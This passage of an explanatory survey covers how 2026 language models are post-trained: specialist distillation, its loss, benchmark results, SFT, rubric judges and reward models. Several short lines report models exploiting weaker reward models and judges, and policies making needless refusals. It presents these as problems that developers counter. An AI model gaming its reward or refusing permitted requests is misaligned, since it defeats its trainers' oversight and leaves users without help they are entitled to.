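DPO also left the model better prepared for the next stage, RLVR. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the 7-billion-parameter model that had been through DPO consistently outscored the one that had only been through SFT. According to the team, DPO makes the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, and RLVR then turns occasional successes into reliable ones.

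### Training specialists and merging them

As developers added more kinds of task to reinforcement learning, the tasks began to interfere with one another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" in which improving one skill makes another worse. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds that when one run includes many kinds of task, each batch contains only a few examples of each kind, so the model learns each one slowly.

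Xiaomi's solution was *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD), which works like Gemma 2's training but gives the student several teachers instead of one. Xiaomi first gave the model general SFT, then made specialists, most of them with reinforcement learning, for skills such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety. Finally, it trained one student to match all the specialists. DeepSeek adopted the approach for V4, with more than ten teachers, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage.

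#### The distillation loss

The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the program sends that answer to the specialist for the subject. The specialist doesn't write anything. It only computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. With $\pi$ for the student, $\pi_i$ for the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ for its weight, the loss is

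$$L(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

This is reverse KL, averaged over the student's own answers. A common way to minimise it is to give each token the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_i(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10 and the token becomes more probable. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and the token becomes less probable.

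The loss is in effect RLHF's KL penalty without the reward, and with a specialist in place of the reference model. The method is attractive because every token gets its own feedback, whereas RLVR gives one score to an answer that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. By default, Xiaomi also adds the advantage from an ordinary outcome reward, which gives the student a way to improve on its teachers.

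#### What merging preserved and lost

The student came close to its teachers on most of Xiaomi's tests and beat them on some. On AIME 2025 its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, while the mathematics specialist scored 93.9. But its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best available teacher for writing was the student itself before distillation.

Nvidia published scores after each stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had SFT, one broad round of RLVR and two rounds of MOPD.

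| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After MOPD | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPVal (professional work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| OmniScience (not inventing facts) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
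| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

On HLE, merging closed only a sixth of the gap between the student and the specialist. Nvidia thinks this is because the specialist had learned new ways of reasoning from SFT on answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student had not been trained on those answers and rarely reasoned in those ways, so it ran into the usual limit of on-policy training: the specialist could provide little useful feedback on the student's own outputs.

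A little SFT can help with this. When Nvidia briefly fine-tuned the student on data like the specialists' before merging, the student scored 46.7 on GDPVal after distillation, compared with 35.3 without this step, but its HLE score barely changed. *MOPD* (2026), a separate study of the method, found a related problem. Replacing the mathematics specialist with a stronger model of different origin made training unstable, and with one version of the loss, training collapsed after about 18 steps.

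Developers still disagree about details of the loss. The advantage above uses only the token the student chose. DeepSeek found this too noisy, so it compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which merges twelve specialists, does the same. Nvidia tried using the whole vocabulary and got worse results on some tasks. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) even uses forward KL, on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens.

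Lambert considers merging specialist models into one model the typical recipe of 2026, and lists "latest GPT models" among those that use it. He gives no source for the GPT models, so their inclusion is much weaker evidence than the published recipes.

### Models that combine skills differently

The Chinese company Z.ai trains GLM-5 on one kind of skill at a time. After SFT comes reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks such as coding and search, then for general conversation. Each stage can damage what the earlier ones taught, so the recipe in *GLM-5* (2026) ends with on-policy distillation from the model's own earlier versions. The recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is also sequential, but distillation comes in the middle, followed by RLHF and then more reinforcement learning on long texts and code. Nvidia's newest models differ even within one release. *Nemotron 3.5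 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Super had an MOPD stage and Lightning did not.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), like R1-Zero, started with reinforcement learning on a model that had not been trained on examples of long reasoning. The company trained three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged them with plain SFT, training one model on answers the three had generated during their training. A light round of reinforcement learning followed, mainly to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. This last round had to include some science and coding problems, because otherwise the model slowly got worse at reasoning.

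Nobody has compared these designs on the same base model and data, so MOPD's popularity doesn't prove that it works better than Microsoft's simpler method.

### What SFT is for now

Instruction tuning still usually comes first, and part of its purpose hasn't changed since FLAN. Xiaomi says its SFT stage turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions in the desired format and style. The demonstrations are different, though. Xiaomi used millions of them, written by its own specialised models.

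SFT now also teaches reasoning. Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 3.5 million worked solutions to programming problems, written by an OpenAI open-weight model. The model scored 85.5 on LiveCodeBench before any reinforcement learning, and all later stages together added only 3.5 points.

The survey by Yu and colleagues describes a tension between SFT as an end in itself and SFT as preparation for reinforcement learning. Imitating the examples as closely as possible gives the best immediate scores, but it can lead the model to try too few different approaches during reinforcement learning. Microsoft ran into the same problem when it used SFT to carry progress from one training run to the next. About a million solutions were enough, and many more risked narrowing the model's answers. Solutions from several late stages of a run also worked better than solutions from the final model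 alone, probably because they were more varied.

Conversation makes up little of this data when measured in tokens. In Microsoft's final SFT mixture, helpfulness and safety accounted for 33 per cent of the examples but only 2 per cent of the tokens, because solutions to science and coding problems are much longer.

### Where human preferences remain

Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward can be used for mathematics, code and many formatting instructions. Judging whether an essay is good or a refusal is sensible requires another method, and increasingly a language model does this using written criteria.

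*DeepSeek-V4* goes furthest. It replaces reward models that output a single number with the policy itself, which judges answers against a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the judge can reason about a case before scoring it. The risk is that a model grading its own answers will overlook the mistakes it tends to make. Xiaomi also uses a language model with rubrics and reference answers to judge helpfulness and safety.

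Nvidia still calls the training of its chat specialist RLHF, and uses a reward model that reasons before it compares two answers. This reward model can take written principles as input, so the researchers can change what they reward between rounds without retraining it, much as Anthropic hoped to do with its constitution. Over-optimisation remains a problem even with better reward models. Nvidia found that larger and more capable policies were more likely to exploit a weaker reward model, so it had to build a new one from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

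Microsoft relies more on people. It trained its reward model only on human annotators' ratings and combined it with AI judges and programs. The AI judges tended to make answers longer and more elaborate in style, and the reward model helped to limit this. That reverses the pattern of 2023, when reward models trained on preferences favoured length.

#### Refusals and honesty

Microsoft does not rely on its reward model to judge safety. The model scores answers from 1 to 5, and in an audit it gave at least a 3 to 87.8 per cent of the answers that broke the company's safety policy. A separate AI judge therefore checks each answer against the policy first, and an answer that fails gets the lowest possible reward, however good it is otherwise. Meta's rule for Llama 2 followed the same principle, but its safety scores came from human comparisons. Microsoft also penalises needless refusals, and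 Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes these and unsafe compliance as defects within a single reward.

The new rewards for honesty are close to what Schulman proposed in 2023. Microsoft gives the highest reward for a correct, confident answer and somewhat less for a correct but hesitant one. It gives zero for declining to answer and the heaviest penalty for a confident mistake. Reference answers come from a search-based system, so the reward depends on whether the answer is true rather than on whether an annotator liked it. Nvidia trained one of its specialist models to abstain when unsure, which probably explains part of the rise in Nemotron 3 Ultra's OmniScience score from 4.8 after SFT to 78.7. This is good evidence that Schulman was right about rewards of this kind.

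#### Tone

Developers have found style the hardest part of the job to leave to models. Microsoft wrote a guide that asks for warmth without sycophancy, few emojis and no long unbroken blocks of text, and used AI judges to enforce it. The judges worked best with a scale of 0, 1 or 2, which was harder for the policy to exploit than detailed rubrics.

Z.ai returned to human writing in GLM-5's last round of reinforcement learning, using answers by human experts as examples of how a good reply should read. It had noticed that a model trained only on model-written answers drifts towards a recognisable machine style, often wordy and formulaic.
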